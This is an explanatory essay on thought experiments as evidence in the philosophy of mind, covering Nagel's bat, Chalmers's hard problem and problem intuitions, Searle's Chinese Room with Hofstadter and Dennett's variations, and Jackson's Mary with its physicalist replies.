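# Intuition pumps and phenomenal intuitions as evidence in the philosophy of mind

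## Experience, intuition and evidence: the terms of the dispute

Philosophers of mind ask what thoughts, feelings and perceptions are, and how they relate to the brain and the body. They often use short invented stories to argue about consciousness. A philosopher describes a scientist who has never seen colour, or a creature that matches a human being atom for atom but feels nothing, and asks what seems true of the case. The philosopher then uses the answer as a premise in an argument about what consciousness is. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) called these stories intuition pumps, meaning thought experiments built to produce a strong intuitive verdict. He thought that many of them do this by misdirecting the reader's imagination. Others, notably David Chalmers, think that some of the verdicts point to a real difficulty for any purely physical account of the mind.

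Several words in this dispute have more than one meaning, so two people can appear to disagree about experience when they are only using "qualia" or "seems" differently.

### Nagel's bat

A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 2018) gives the standard examples of seeing a bright red square and feeling pain. The standard example of a state that is not phenomenally conscious is a person's belief that Paris is in France while they are thinking of something else.

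The phrase "what it is like" became widely used after Thomas Nagel claimed, in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism. Nagel meant how things are for the subject, not what they resemble, as when someone asks what rabbit tastes like.

Nagel chose bats because hardly anyone doubts that mammals have experiences, yet a bat's main way of perceiving is unlike any human sense. Most bats find their way by echolocation, sending out high-frequency shrieks and detecting the echoes. A person can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. At best, this tells the person what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, but human imagination can draw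 only on human experience.

Nagel concluded from this that grasping what any experience is like requires taking up the point of view of the creature that has it, or one fairly close to it. Scientific explanation usually moves away from particular points of view. A Martian without eyesight could understand lightning perfectly well, because lightning is distinct from the flash that people see, and a physicist can describe it without mentioning the flash. But a theory of experience has to explain what the experience is like for its subject, so a scientist who leaves that out moves further from the subject matter. Nagel could find no existing model of reduction (the explanation of one kind of thing wholly in terms of another) that did not leave it out.

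Nagel argued that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could be true, much as an early Greek philosopher could not have understood the statement that matter is energy. Readers often credit the essay with the stronger conclusion that physicalism is false, but Nagel wrote that "it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism must be false." One can have good reason to believe a claim without understanding how it could be true. Someone who locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later has reason to think that the caterpillar became the butterfly, without any idea how. Nagel thought there was some reason of this kind to believe that sensations are physical processes.

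In the notes to the essay, Nagel also denies claiming that nobody could ever know what it is like to be a bat, and allows that a person who knew how blind people detect obstacles by clicking might roughly imagine a bat's sonar. Nagel adds that the argument does not assume that experience is private to one owner, or that people cannot be wrong about their own experiences. In the preface to an anniversary edition of *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (2024) calls the bat "just a subsidiary step" and objects to readers who take the essay to put consciousness beyond science. Nagel does now go further than the essay in one respect, by saying outright that the physical sciences give an incomplete description of nature.

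The bat example has a weakness as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* points out that it raises distracting questions about the limits of human imagination, and physicalism does not obviously depend on those limits. A physicalist can agree that people cannot imagine what echolocation is like for a bat and ask why that should show anything about what echolocation is.

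### The positions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* defines physicalism as the thesis that everything is physical, or that everything supervenes on the physical. The second version means that no two worlds could differ in any way without differing physically. Physicalists do not deny that there are minds, nations or moral codes. Chalmers cites a survey of professional philosophers, published in 2014, in which 56% endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27% rejected it.

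Dualists hold that the mental is something over and above the physical. René Descartes believed in two substances, matter and an immaterial thing that thinks. In *Property Dualism*, Vintiadis contrasts this with the now quite popular view that all substance is material but has two essentially different kinds of property, physical and mental.

Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a particular mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states, on this view, to mouse traps. Anything that does the job of a mouse trap is one, whatever its material, whereas a diamond has to be made of the right stuff. In an example from *Qualia* (Kind 2026), a functionalist might define pain as the state that results from cuts and burns, produces the belief that something is wrong and the desire for relief, and leads to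 groaning and pulling away. Critics reply that a state could play that whole role without hurting.

Qualia are the supposed felt qualities of experience, such as the hurtfulness of pain or the look of turquoise. What a person commits to by believing in them depends on the definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* distinguishes four uses of the term. In the broadest, qualia are the aspects of experience that people find when they attend to what it is like, and their existence is hard to deny. In the narrowest, which the encyclopedia associates with Dennett, they are intrinsic (belonging to the experience itself, regardless of its relations to anything else), non-physical, impossible to describe, and impossible for their owner to be wrong about. A philosopher who denies that qualia exist may be rejecting only qualia in this narrowest sense. Phenomenal realism, the view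 that phenomenal consciousness exists, does not require qualia in that sense either, and many realists are physicalists.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why physical processing should come with experience at all. He contrasted it with "easy" problems, such as how a brain discriminates between stimuli, focuses attention, controls behaviour or reports its own states. Chalmers guessed that these would take a century or two of work, but he called them easy because researchers know that solving one means finding the mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is supposed to remain even after they have found all the mechanisms.

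Chalmers supported this by comparing two remarks. Someone who says that biologists have explained how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but not how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene", since being a gene just is storing and transmitting hereditary information. But someone who says that neuroscientists have explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, but not how any of it is experienced, seems to be raising a further question, and Chalmers concluded that there is one. A sceptic can accept that the two remarks sound different and still doubt the conclusion, because a bad question might sound like a good one while a science is at an early and confused stage. So the statement of the hard problem already relies on the intuition that there is a further question about experience.

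### Three things called intuitions

Philosophers in this debate use "intuition" for at least three different things.

A case judgement is a verdict about an imagined situation. In the usual example, Mary has learned every physical fact about colour vision inside a black-and-white room, then walks out and sees a ripe tomato. Most philosophers who discuss the case are inclined to judge that she learns something.

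An introspective judgement is a judgement about one's own present experience, such as "I am feeling pain now". People make such judgements all the time, and doing so requires neither a thought experiment nor an opinion about how the mind relates to the body.

Chalmers uses the term "problem intuition" for a judgement, or a disposition to judge, that consciousness poses some special problem. "I can't see how consciousness could be physical" expresses one. The term can cover conclusions that people reach by argument, but Chalmers is mainly interested in the intuitions that come before any argument. He calls the task of explaining why people have problem intuitions the meta-problem of consciousness.

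The categories overlap, since a judgement about Mary can bring out a problem intuition, and Chalmers counts that judgement as a problem intuition itself. But some physicalists accept the judgement about the case and still reject the idea that experience is non-physical. They agree that Mary learns something, but some say she gains an ability to recognise and imagine red, while others say she comes to know an old fact in a new way.

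For the same reason, evidence against one of the three need not be evidence against the other two. Kind reports a physicalist reply that perhaps readers picture a Mary who knows a great deal of science, and never manage to picture one who knows all the physical facts. If so, the verdict about Mary is a poor guide to whether physicalism is true. But this gives no reason to doubt that people feel toothaches, and people who have never heard of Mary may still find it just as hard to see how a brain could feel anything.

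Errors of introspection similarly undermine only some claims about experience. Chalmers thinks that visual experience at first seems detailed across the whole visual field, and that this is an illusion. If he is right, we shouldn't trust every report of what an experience contains. But the verdict about Mary requires only that there is something it is like to see red, which would be true even if Mary described the experience badly.

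A problem intuition can also be undermined without casting doubt on the existence of experience. In a footnote to the bat essay, Nagel suggested why a pain and its brain state seem separable. People imagine a brain state by putting themselves in a condition like that of seeing one, and a pain by putting themselves in a condition a little like being in pain. They can do either without the other, so the pain will seem able to occur without the brain state even if the two are necessarily connected. Someone convinced by this explanation should stop treating the apparent separability as evidence for dualism, but has no reason yet to doubt that there are pains.

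The three kinds may still be related, but a philosopher who moves from one to another has to show how they are connected. Jackson tries to do this in the knowledge argument, for which he invented Mary. In the general pattern described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the arguer first establishes an epistemic gap, which means that some truths about experience cannot be deduced from the physical truths by reasoning alone, and then infers a metaphysical gap, a gap in the world itself. The judgement that Mary learns something supports only the first step.

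### Chalmers's four classes

Chalmers sorts the central problem intuitions into four classes. Explanatory intuitions concern the difficulty of explaining consciousness, such as the thought that an account of everything the brain does would still leave experience out. Metaphysical intuitions concern what consciousness is, for instance that it is not physical. Knowledge intuitions concern special ways of knowing about experience, or special obstacles to doing so, such as the thought that it is hard to know what it is like to be a bat. Modal intuitions concern what is possible or conceivable. The best-known example is that there could be a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experience.

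Chalmers treats the explanatory and metaphysical classes of intuition as the most central, and mentions related intuitions outside the four classes, including the common one that robots are not conscious. A person can have intuitions of one class without those of another. For example, someone can find consciousness baffling to explain but have no inclination to call it non-physical, which was roughly Nagel's position in 1974. In 2018 Chalmers predicted that explanatory intuitions would prove somewhat more widespread than metaphysical ones, and knowledge intuitions more widespread than intuitions about conceivability, but he admitted that there was very little experimental work to base this on.

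Each of these intuitions is rejected by some people, but a person can reject a claim on reflection and still feel drawn to it. A convinced physicalist may feel inclined towards dualism but find the arguments for physicalism stronger. Chalmers leaves open whether all physicalists feel this inclination.

### Two readings of "it seems to me"

A physicalist who still feels drawn to dualism is like someone looking at a pencil in a glass of water. The pencil seems bent, but the observer does not believe it is. *Seemings* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2024) uses this example, from which many philosophers conclude that a seeming cannot simply be a belief. So "it seems to me that p", where p is any claim, could report at least two things.

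"It seems to me that p" can mean that the speaker is inclined to judge that p, even if they resist the inclination, as they might when a pencil in water looks bent. It can also mean that p appears to the speaker in a way that has its own feel. The two usually go together, but someone who knows optics well may no longer be tempted to judge the pencil bent, even though it looks as bent as ever. When someone says "it seems to me that Mary learns something", it is much less clear that they have any felt appearance besides the inclination to say so.

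Dennett held that seeming is a matter of judging, with no further inner appearance behind the judgement. Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, calls this reduction implausible for the senses. Carman grants that sensory appearances are hard to describe, but objects that this is no reason to say there are none apart from people's judgements. The case of the optician's pencil is at least awkward for Dennett, because he has to find a judgement, or some remnant of one, in a person who sincerely reports no temptation to make it.

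The choice matters most for illusionism, whose strong form holds that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. If seeming requires a felt appearance, then the illusion is itself phenomenal consciousness and the view contradicts itself. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* makes this objection and argues that treating the seeming as a cognitive state does not give illusionists what they need either. Chalmers also thinks illusionism is false, but he disagrees that it is contradictory, because illusionists can say that people mistakenly judge that they have experiences.

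The central question is which of these states, if any, are evidence, and what they are evidence of. The judgment that Mary learns something might be evidence that experience has non-physical properties, or only evidence about how people think of knowledge. "I am in pain" might be evidence of a pain, or only of the speaker's belief that there is one. The conviction that consciousness could not be physical might reflect what consciousness is like, or it might be a by-product of the way brains keep track of their own states, in which case it would be useful to psychologists but would not support dualism. If a seeming is a felt appearance, its occurrence is enough to establish that phenomenal consciousness exists, even if it misleads about everything else. If it is an inclination to judge, its occurrence does not establish this, and anyone who offers it as evidence has to explain why it should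 count.

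## How an intuition pump works and how Dennett tests one

A judgement about a thought experiment can count as evidence only after someone finds out what in the story produced it. Dennett does this by changing the story's details and seeing whether the judgement changes. He developed the method with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter while they were criticising John Searle's Chinese Room, the thought experiment for which Dennett had invented the term "intuition pump".

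### The term from 1980 to 2013

In *The milk of human intentionality*, a short reply to Searle, Dennett (1980) described an intuition pump as a device that provokes a family of intuitions by producing variations on a basic thought experiment. He called it "not, typically, an engine of discovery, but a persuader or pedagogical tool", which someone who has already seen the truth uses to persuade others. Dennett said he loved to use intuition pumps himself and objected only to their abuse. He thought Searle had won his readers' agreement by presenting the case misleadingly.

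Four years later, in *Elbow Room*, a book about free will, Dennett wrote that an intuition pump directs the reader's attention to the features its author considers important and away from hard-to-follow details. He saw nothing wrong with this in principle, because philosophers ought to help people see the forest as well as the trees. But he thought philosophers often abuse intuition pumps, though seldom deliberately.

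By the 1990s Dennett was giving pumps a central place in the history of philosophy. In remarks printed in Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), he said that Plato's cave, Descartes's evil demon and Hobbes's state of nature are all pumps. He knew of no philosopher who thought any of them a logically sound argument, yet he called them the real legacy of philosophy. His 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* defines pumps as little stories designed to provoke a "heartfelt, table-thumping intuition" about whatever thesis the author is defending. Reviewers usually repeat this definition, as Goldberg does in *Intuition Pumps by Daniel C. Dennett*. Dennett now wrote that some pumps are excellent, some are dubious, and only a few are downright deceptive. He also denied that he had ever meant the term to be disparaging, which is hard to reconcile with his remark in Brockman's piece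 that its first use was derogatory.

Dennett's definition stayed much the same over these years, but he came to expect more of a pump. In his 1980 account, a pump's author normally knew the answer beforehand. In his 2013 account, a well-made pump can be useful in either of two ways. If its verdict is reliable, it keeps people from a tempting mistake. If the verdict still looks dubious, the pump helps people see what is wrong with the assumptions behind the story, so a philosopher can learn something from it without having known the truth at the start. In a talk for the video publisher Big Think, Dennett said that pumps are particularly valuable when people are confused about what the right questions are.

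### The Chinese Room

Searle argued against a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer running the right program literally understands things, and that the program explains how people understand them. His example was the work of Roger Schank, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not mention whether he did. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they drew on stored general information about restaurants.

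In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, Searle (1980) asked what it would be like to carry out such a program by hand. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. He can identify the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers and the English rules the program. Eventually the rules become so good, and Searle so quick at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, in the ordinary way.

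Searle says that he understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. Yet with the Chinese stories, he argues, he does everything that a computer does when it runs the program. If he can do all that without understanding, then running the program is not enough for understanding, and a machine that runs it has nothing that he lacks. The argument uses no details of Schank's program, so Searle applies the conclusion to every program. He grants that his example does not rule out that running a program is part of what happens when people understand a story, but he thinks that nobody has given any reason to believe it.

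Some researchers at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle called this the systems reply. He answered by supposing that the man memorises all the rules and symbols, does the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is then inside the man, and he still understands no Chinese. Even if he now contains two subsystems, one for each language, the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right outputs, and Searle's example was meant to show that right outputs are not enough. He added that a stomach can also be described as taking in and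 processing information, so the same reasoning would imply that stomachs understand things.

The memorising step proves less than Searle suggests. The man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that nothing in him understands it, which is the point in dispute. Searle put his case better in a 1982 exchange of letters with Dennett in The New York Review of Books. He accepted that a whole system can have properties its parts lack, but objected that neither the man nor the system, however large, has any way of attaching meanings to the symbols. This version does not need the memorising step, but it depends on the claim that manipulating symbols by their shapes can never amount to grasping what they mean. A defender of the systems reply will want an argument for that claim.

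### Turning the five knobs

Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted Searle's article in their 1981 anthology *The Mind's I* and added a commentary. They treated the Chinese Room as one setting of a machine that generates thought experiments and has at least five knobs. Their alternative setting was a story that the philosopher John Haugeland had put to Searle, in which a woman's neurons can no longer pass chemical signals to one another. A tiny, very fast demon lives in her brain, and whenever a neuron should have signalled to its neighbour, the demon tickles the neighbour just as the signal would have. Her brain then works exactly as a healthy one would.

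| Knob | Searle's room | Haugeland's demon |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Paper and symbols | Neurons and chemicals |
| Level of detail | Concepts and ideas | The firing of neurons |
| Size | A room | A brain |
| Who is inside | A human being | A minute demon |
| Speed | One operation every few seconds | Fast enough to keep up with a brain |

Hofstadter and Dennett did not survey anyone, so the evidence for each knob's effect is what they, and readers who try the variations, are inclined to say.

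Paper seems unlikely to understand Chinese, and beer cans, another of Searle's examples, seem even less likely to. The intuition that the system doesn't understand weakens as its material becomes more like a brain. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined someone's brain cells being replaced one by one with computer chips, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. The person would keep talking as before. Pylyshyn asked whether Searle would have to say that the words eventually stopped meaning anything, and Hofstadter and Dennett complained that Searle gives no clear way to tell when that would happen.

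The second knob sets how closely the program imitates a brain. If the rules deal with general concepts, as Schank's did, they look like a clever way of producing answers. If they track every synapse in the brain of a particular Chinese speaker, it is harder to be sure that they leave out what matters. But Searle tried a similar setting himself, with a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes laid out like a Chinese speaker's neurons, and judged that neither the man nor the pipes understood anything. In the 2013 book Dennett turned a related knob, the level at which one describes the program. Readers who picture one rule about shapes after another will find no comprehension anywhere, but they may find it quite possible that the system comprehends if they picture what the program is doing overall, with the knowledge of the world it would need to hold a conversation.

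Changing the size changes what the reader pictures, though size ought to be the least important of the five. A room with a man in it looks like a man and some equipment, so it is easy to ask about the man alone. If everything is shrunk to fit inside a skull, the reader sees one person, whose inner workings are out of sight.

Hofstadter and Dennett called the fourth knob critical. Searle's man is the reader's size, speaks the reader's language and can report that he understands nothing, so readers put themselves in his place and feel the lack of understanding. If a mindless mechanism does the same work, readers have nobody inside to identify with and must ask whether the system itself understands. The simulated speaker would insist, in Chinese, that she understands, but Searle asks readers to disregard what she says.

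Hofstadter and Dennett estimate that, at a human pace, the simulated speaker might give one answer in a century. Few people can think of something so slow as a partner in conversation. Speeding up the simulation makes it much easier to take the speaker's point of view.

When Haugeland asked whether the woman with the demon still thinks, Searle said that she does, because her neurons have the right causal powers and only need some help. Hofstadter and Dennett took this as a surrender to the systems reply. The demon understands nothing the woman says, and Searle ignored the demon and listened to the woman, as defenders of that reply recommend.

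That goes too far, because the variation turns all five knobs at once and so cannot show which of them changed the verdict. Searle also had a reason for the different verdicts, since he thinks neurons can produce understanding and paper cannot. But in giving that answer he concedes that an uncomprehending worker can do the work inside a system that understands. The man's ignorance therefore cannot by itself show that the room lacks understanding, and Searle also needs the claim about neurons and paper. Hofstadter and Dennett then reset only the size and speed, imagining the woman's brain as large as the Earth, with a demon of human size working at a human pace. They thought the systems reply should be just as compelling here, and declined to guess what Searle would say.

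### The rule and its limits

In his talk *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, Dennett credited Hofstadter with the advice to "twiddle all the knobs" and compared it to finding out what a gadget does. He said that some stories work well until someone turns the knobs and notices that they depend on people not thinking clearly about some part of the problem. By this test, if a verdict changes with details that should not matter, those details produced it.

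The rule applies only once someone has decided which details should not matter, and Searle and Dennett disagree about which those are in the Chinese Room. Searle thinks material matters a great deal, so he can say that a verdict that changes between paper and neurons reflects a real difference. Dennett thinks speed matters. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) compared two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world, and he was willing to call only that one a mind. So by his own account, someone who becomes more willing to say the room understands as it speeds up is not necessarily making a mistake.

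The test is most effective when a story's author agrees that a detail is irrelevant, as Searle does about the amount of paper in the room. Searle wrote that it was hard to believe that a person together with "bits of paper" might understand Chinese. Dennett asked in The New York Review of Books how people would react to a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff. Searle replied that the size of the system makes no difference. If he is right, anyone who was sure that the first system doesn't understand Chinese but is less sure about the second was not relying on Searle's reason.

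Hofstadter and Dennett accidentally tested the same detail when they misquoted Searle, printing "a few slips of paper" in place of "bits of paper" five times. Searle protested that this reversed his meaning, since his program would obviously fill a very large number of bits of paper. Dennett apologised but said that nothing in the argument depended on the wording. In the 2013 book he added that if such a small change could disable the thought experiment, readers ought to know that.

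A verdict that fails the test may still be true. Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, said explicitly that his variations did not prove that a computer could understand anything. In his view, if someone imagines the program in its full complexity and then has no idea whether the system understands, they have already seen that Searle's "obvious" verdict came from imagining too simple a case.

Passing the test doesn't make a verdict true either. For centuries many people thought it obvious that heavy things fall faster than light ones because they are heavier. That judgement stays the same when one changes the material, the height or the person who drops them, but it is false. A verdict can be stable because it responds to something real, or because the same mistaken habit of thought produces it in every version. So Dennett asked for more than stability. He admitted that he could not prove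 Chalmers wrong about the hard problem, and he called the intuition behind it potent and hard to deny. But he complained that it had produced no striking predictions and explained nothing otherwise baffling. That is a fair complaint about a theory, but less fair if the intuition is only a recognition that existing theories have left something out, because someone can notice a gap without having anything to fill it.

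### Stories far from reality

Another of Dennett's rules is that thought experiments become less useful as they depart further from reality. He asked whether something atom-for-atom like a shark would be a shark if a cow gave birth to it. He thought a biologist would take the question for a laboured joke. He had the same opinion of several famous philosophical stories that require the laws of nature to fail, including the zombie story.

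Physicists, however, use impossible cases all the time. Galileo reasoned about motion without friction, though every surface has some. Dennett raised this objection himself and answered that his rule of thumb comes from the comparison with Galileo, presumably because ignoring friction is a much smaller departure from reality than a cow giving birth to a shark. But the example suggests that ignoring friction is safe because physicists know what it contributes, not because the departure is small. They can make a surface smoother and smoother, see how the motion changes, and calculate what would happen at the limit. Nobody knows what has supposedly been removed from a physical duplicate without experience, or how to remove it by degrees.

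Physicists may also rely less than philosophers do on imagination to judge a case. Norton (2004) argues in *On Thought Experiments* that thought experiments in science are arguments in picturesque form. Rowbottom, in *Intuitions in Science*, calls them "argument pumps" and questions the idea that intuitions play the same role in them as perceptions do in real experiments. If that is right, a physicist can check an impossible case by checking the premises and steps of the argument. Bunzl draws a similar distinction within philosophy. Verdicts about personal identity, such as whether someone has moved into another body, change easily with how the author presents the case, while verdicts about Gettier cases, in which a person has a justified true belief that is not knowledge, do not. Bunzl thinks this is because people reach the Gettier verdicts by inference and the personal-identity verdicts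 by imagination.

Elke Brendel's *Intuition Pumps and the Proper Use of Thought Experiments* (2004) treats this kind of checking as part of using a thought experiment properly. Brendel defends a naturalistic account of intuitions, meant to explain how an imagined case can be informative and to let philosophers reconstruct thought experiments as arguments. Legitimate thought experiments can then be used in philosophical reasoning. A bad intuition pump discourages reflection and relies on a misleading intuition to persuade. Brendel therefore accepts that intuitions have a role, but anyone who uses a thought experiment has to show which premise each intuition supports.

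Searle offered his own reconstruction. In the version Dennett quotes in *Fast Thinking*, the premises are that programs are purely formal, that syntax (the manipulation of symbols by form) is not sufficient for semantics (meaning), and that minds have mental contents. It follows that no program is by itself sufficient for a mind. Searle described the room as a parable that reminds people of the obvious truth that the man has the syntax without the meaning. Dennett rejected the second premise, at least for a program running on a fast enough machine, and criticized the other two. He also argued that people agree with Searle because they imagine being the man in the room and already find it hard to believe that a machine could be conscious, rather than because the formal argument persuades them. The two men never made much more progress. In 1995 Searle was still asking which of the three premises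 Dennett rejected, and Dennett was complaining that Searle only repeated the story and ignored the published criticisms of it.

### Dennett's own stories

Dennett admitted that his counter-stories are intuition pumps too, and one can turn their knobs as well. Suppose that Haugeland's demon takes over more and more of the work, until the woman's neurons do nothing and the demon keeps track of everything on paper. Many people who were sure at the start that she understands will be less sure by the end. The 1982 letters contain a smaller example. Dennett had claimed that he understands English and his brain does not, and Searle said that this was as implausible as insisting "I digest pizza" while denying that one's stomach does. Dennett told readers to change the verb to "enjoy", since nobody thinks that a stomach enjoys pizza. The verdict does change with the verb, but the dispute is about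 whether understanding is more like digesting or more like enjoying.

Reviewers of the 2013 book noticed how closely its tools fit Dennett's opinions. By Goldberg's account, the first twelve of its seventy-seven tools are for general use, and the next sixty-one concern meaning, evolution, consciousness and free will, subjects on which Dennett had well-known views. The reviewer at Conscious Entities, a website about theories of consciousness, suspected Dennett of hoping that readers who accepted the tools would accept his theories too. In Times Higher Education's *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett*, the reviewer found some of the stories so long that "one cannot see the pump for the knobs". These criticisms don't show that Dennett's verdicts are wrong, but they do mean that his verdicts have to pass the same test as Searle's. The test also applies to Dennett's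 later variations on the story of Mary.

A more serious charge is that Dennett throws out obvious intuitions whenever they conflict with science. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, reply that he revises intuitions rather than dismissing them. On their reading, an intuition is a judgement that expresses a person's practical skill with a word. People acquire this skill over years of talking to one another, and it serves them well in familiar situations. It may be unreliable for questions that ordinary talk never had to settle, and it can change as people learn more. Williams and Barwich attribute to Dennett an "empirical sensitivity constraint", under which philosophers should draw on the best current science to work out when a term such as "conscious" applies.

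Partway through his 2013 book, Dennett teaches readers to program a very simple computer and sends them off to practise for a few hours. The exercise shows them how steps that involve no comprehension can add up to competent behaviour, and it may change their intuitions about minds. Dennett also wanted philosophers to map carefully what ordinary people think, and he advised people who find it obvious that there are qualia to set that intuition aside until they had considered the alternatives. He is therefore less opposed to intuitions than Paul Thagard, who rejects them as evidence altogether.

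Williams and Barwich go further than Dennett in holding that intuition pumps contribute to genuine discovery. They present this as a correction, quoting his remark that a pump is not typically an engine of discovery and citing it to his 2013 book. But the remark comes from his 1980 reply to Searle, and by 2013 his view was already closer to theirs.

Their defence will not persuade someone who doubts that science can correct a judgement about what experience is like, because anyone who applies the constraint already assumes that it can. Williams and Barwich themselves say that scientific findings require interpretation and that nobody interprets data from a neutral position. They mention the complaint of Patricia Churchland and V. S. Ramachandran that Dennett's liking for behaviourist and engineering explanations distorted his reading of research on vision, though they side with Dennett on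 that dispute. A reader whose intuitions have changed after a few hours of programming therefore still has to ask whether the exercise corrected them or only replaced them with the programmer's.

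## Mary and the colour she has never seen

Dennett was most persistent in varying the details of the story of Mary, the colour scientist in the black-and-white room. Frank Jackson invented her in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) and restated the argument in "What Mary Didn't Know" (1986). Most physicalists who reject Jackson's conclusion still agree that Mary makes some kind of discovery when she first sees red, but Dennett thought she need not.

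### The knowledge argument

Mary watches lectures on a black-and-white television until she knows everything that a completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology could teach her. She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this eventually leads someone's vocal cords to move as they say "The sky is blue". Then she walks out of the room, or someone gives her a colour television. Jackson wrote that it "seems just obvious" that she will learn something about the world and about people's visual experience of it.

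The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the intuition about Mary into three claims. Together with Jackson's assumption about what physicalism requires, they give the argument four premises:

1. Complete knowledge: before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical truth about colour vision.
2. Learning: when she leaves and sees red, she learns a further truth, about what it is like to see red.
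3. Non-deducibility: if Mary knew every physical truth and still had this one to learn, then nobody could deduce it from the physical truths by reasoning alone.
4. If physicalism is true, a good enough reasoner could deduce every truth about colour experience from the physical truths.

The argument's conclusion is that physicalism is false. Of its premises, only the claim that Mary learns something when she first sees the colour is a judgement about the case. Her complete knowledge is a stipulation of the story, and the claim that she could not have deduced what she learns relies on the thought that such a good scientist would already have done so if it were possible.

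Nobody denies that Mary has a new experience when she leaves the room, but the claim that she learns something is stronger. In the room, she did not know what other people's experiences of red were like, although she knew exactly what their brains did when they looked at roses. Jackson thought she was missing knowledge about the world, not just an experience of her own.

The fourth premise needs a defence, because many physicalists compare experience to water. Water could not have been anything other than H2O, yet nobody could have discovered this by reasoning alone. Physical truths might fix the truths about experience in the same way, even though nobody could deduce the latter from the former. Jackson replied in 1995 that the comparison leaves out part of the physical story. One can deduce that water covers most of the planet from the fact that H2O does, but only by adding that H2O is the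 clear, nearly tasteless stuff that fills the lakes and oceans. The added fact is enough because being water is a matter of playing that role. Jackson argued that, if physicalism is true, a reasoner should likewise be able to deduce the psychological story from a rich enough physical one.

Philosophers had told similar stories before. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of atoms, and claimed that the archangel could not predict what ammonia smells like. A physicalist can deny this, and then neither side has anything more to say. Denying that Mary learns something is harder, because a physicalist who thinks she already knew what red is like has to explain why she seems to find out.

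### Replies that accept the judgement

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains only abilities. On their view, knowing what red is like is just being able to recognise it on sight, imagine it and remember it. No lecture could have given her these abilities, just as no lecture can teach someone to swim, so her ignorance in the room does not show that the lectures left out any truth. Brian Loar objected that Mary can now reason from thoughts such as "if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that". What follows "if" has to be something true or false, and an ability is neither. Other physicalists say that Mary becomes acquainted with red, much as a traveller becomes acquainted with a city by going there. Acquaintance has to mean more than having seen red, since everyone already accepts that she has now done that.

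According to Byrne's (2006) review *There's Something About Mary*, the most popular reply is that Mary does learn something but that the physical facts had already settled it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the knowledge argument explains one version with John, who is in Amsterdam but thinks he is in Venice. He has also forgotten that he is John, so he may know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say he has only come to know an old fact in a new way. Mary likewise knew all about the state people are in when they see red, and now knows about it under a concept she acquired by being in that state herself. Chalmers objects that the new concept has to be rich enough to explain how much she seems to learn, and he suspects that any concept that rich will involve something non-physical.

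Byrne thinks a physicalist can block the argument with less effort. Suppose a monkey called Fred is a brilliant logician who can do simple arithmetic and knows that there are seventeen peanuts on the floor. It is a theorem that there are seventeen plane symmetry groups, the basic types of repeating pattern on a flat surface, so one can deduce that there are as many peanuts as plane symmetry groups. Fred cannot deduce this because he has no idea what a symmetry group is. If Mary lacks the concept of what red is like until she sees red, she is in Fred's position. Her failure to deduce the truth then shows only that she could not think it, and physicalism does not require that everyone can think every truth.

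Martine Nida-Rümelin's case of Marianna separates the two things Mary gains. Marianna also grows up without colours, but before her release she spends some time in a room with abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, so she now has the concepts. When she looks at a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, she can wonder which one shows the colour other people see when they look at a clear sky, and it seems that she cannot tell. Fred could not ask his question, so Byrne's comparison no longer fits. But Marianna could find the answer by scanning her own brain while she looks at each slide and comparing the scans with what she knows about people looking at the sky. A physicalist can say that her ignorance is like John's, because she would need an observation as well as reasoning, and so would he to find out which person he is.

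### The blue banana

Dennett thought that these replies conceded too much to Jackson. In *Qualia Disqualified*, a chapter of his 1991 book *Consciousness Explained*, he gave the story another ending. Mary's captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. She takes one look and tells them that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. When they ask how she knew, she reminds them that she knows everything about the physical causes and effects of colour vision. She had already written down exactly what effect a yellow or a blue object would have on her nervous system, so she knew what thoughts each would give her. The colour did not surprise her at all.

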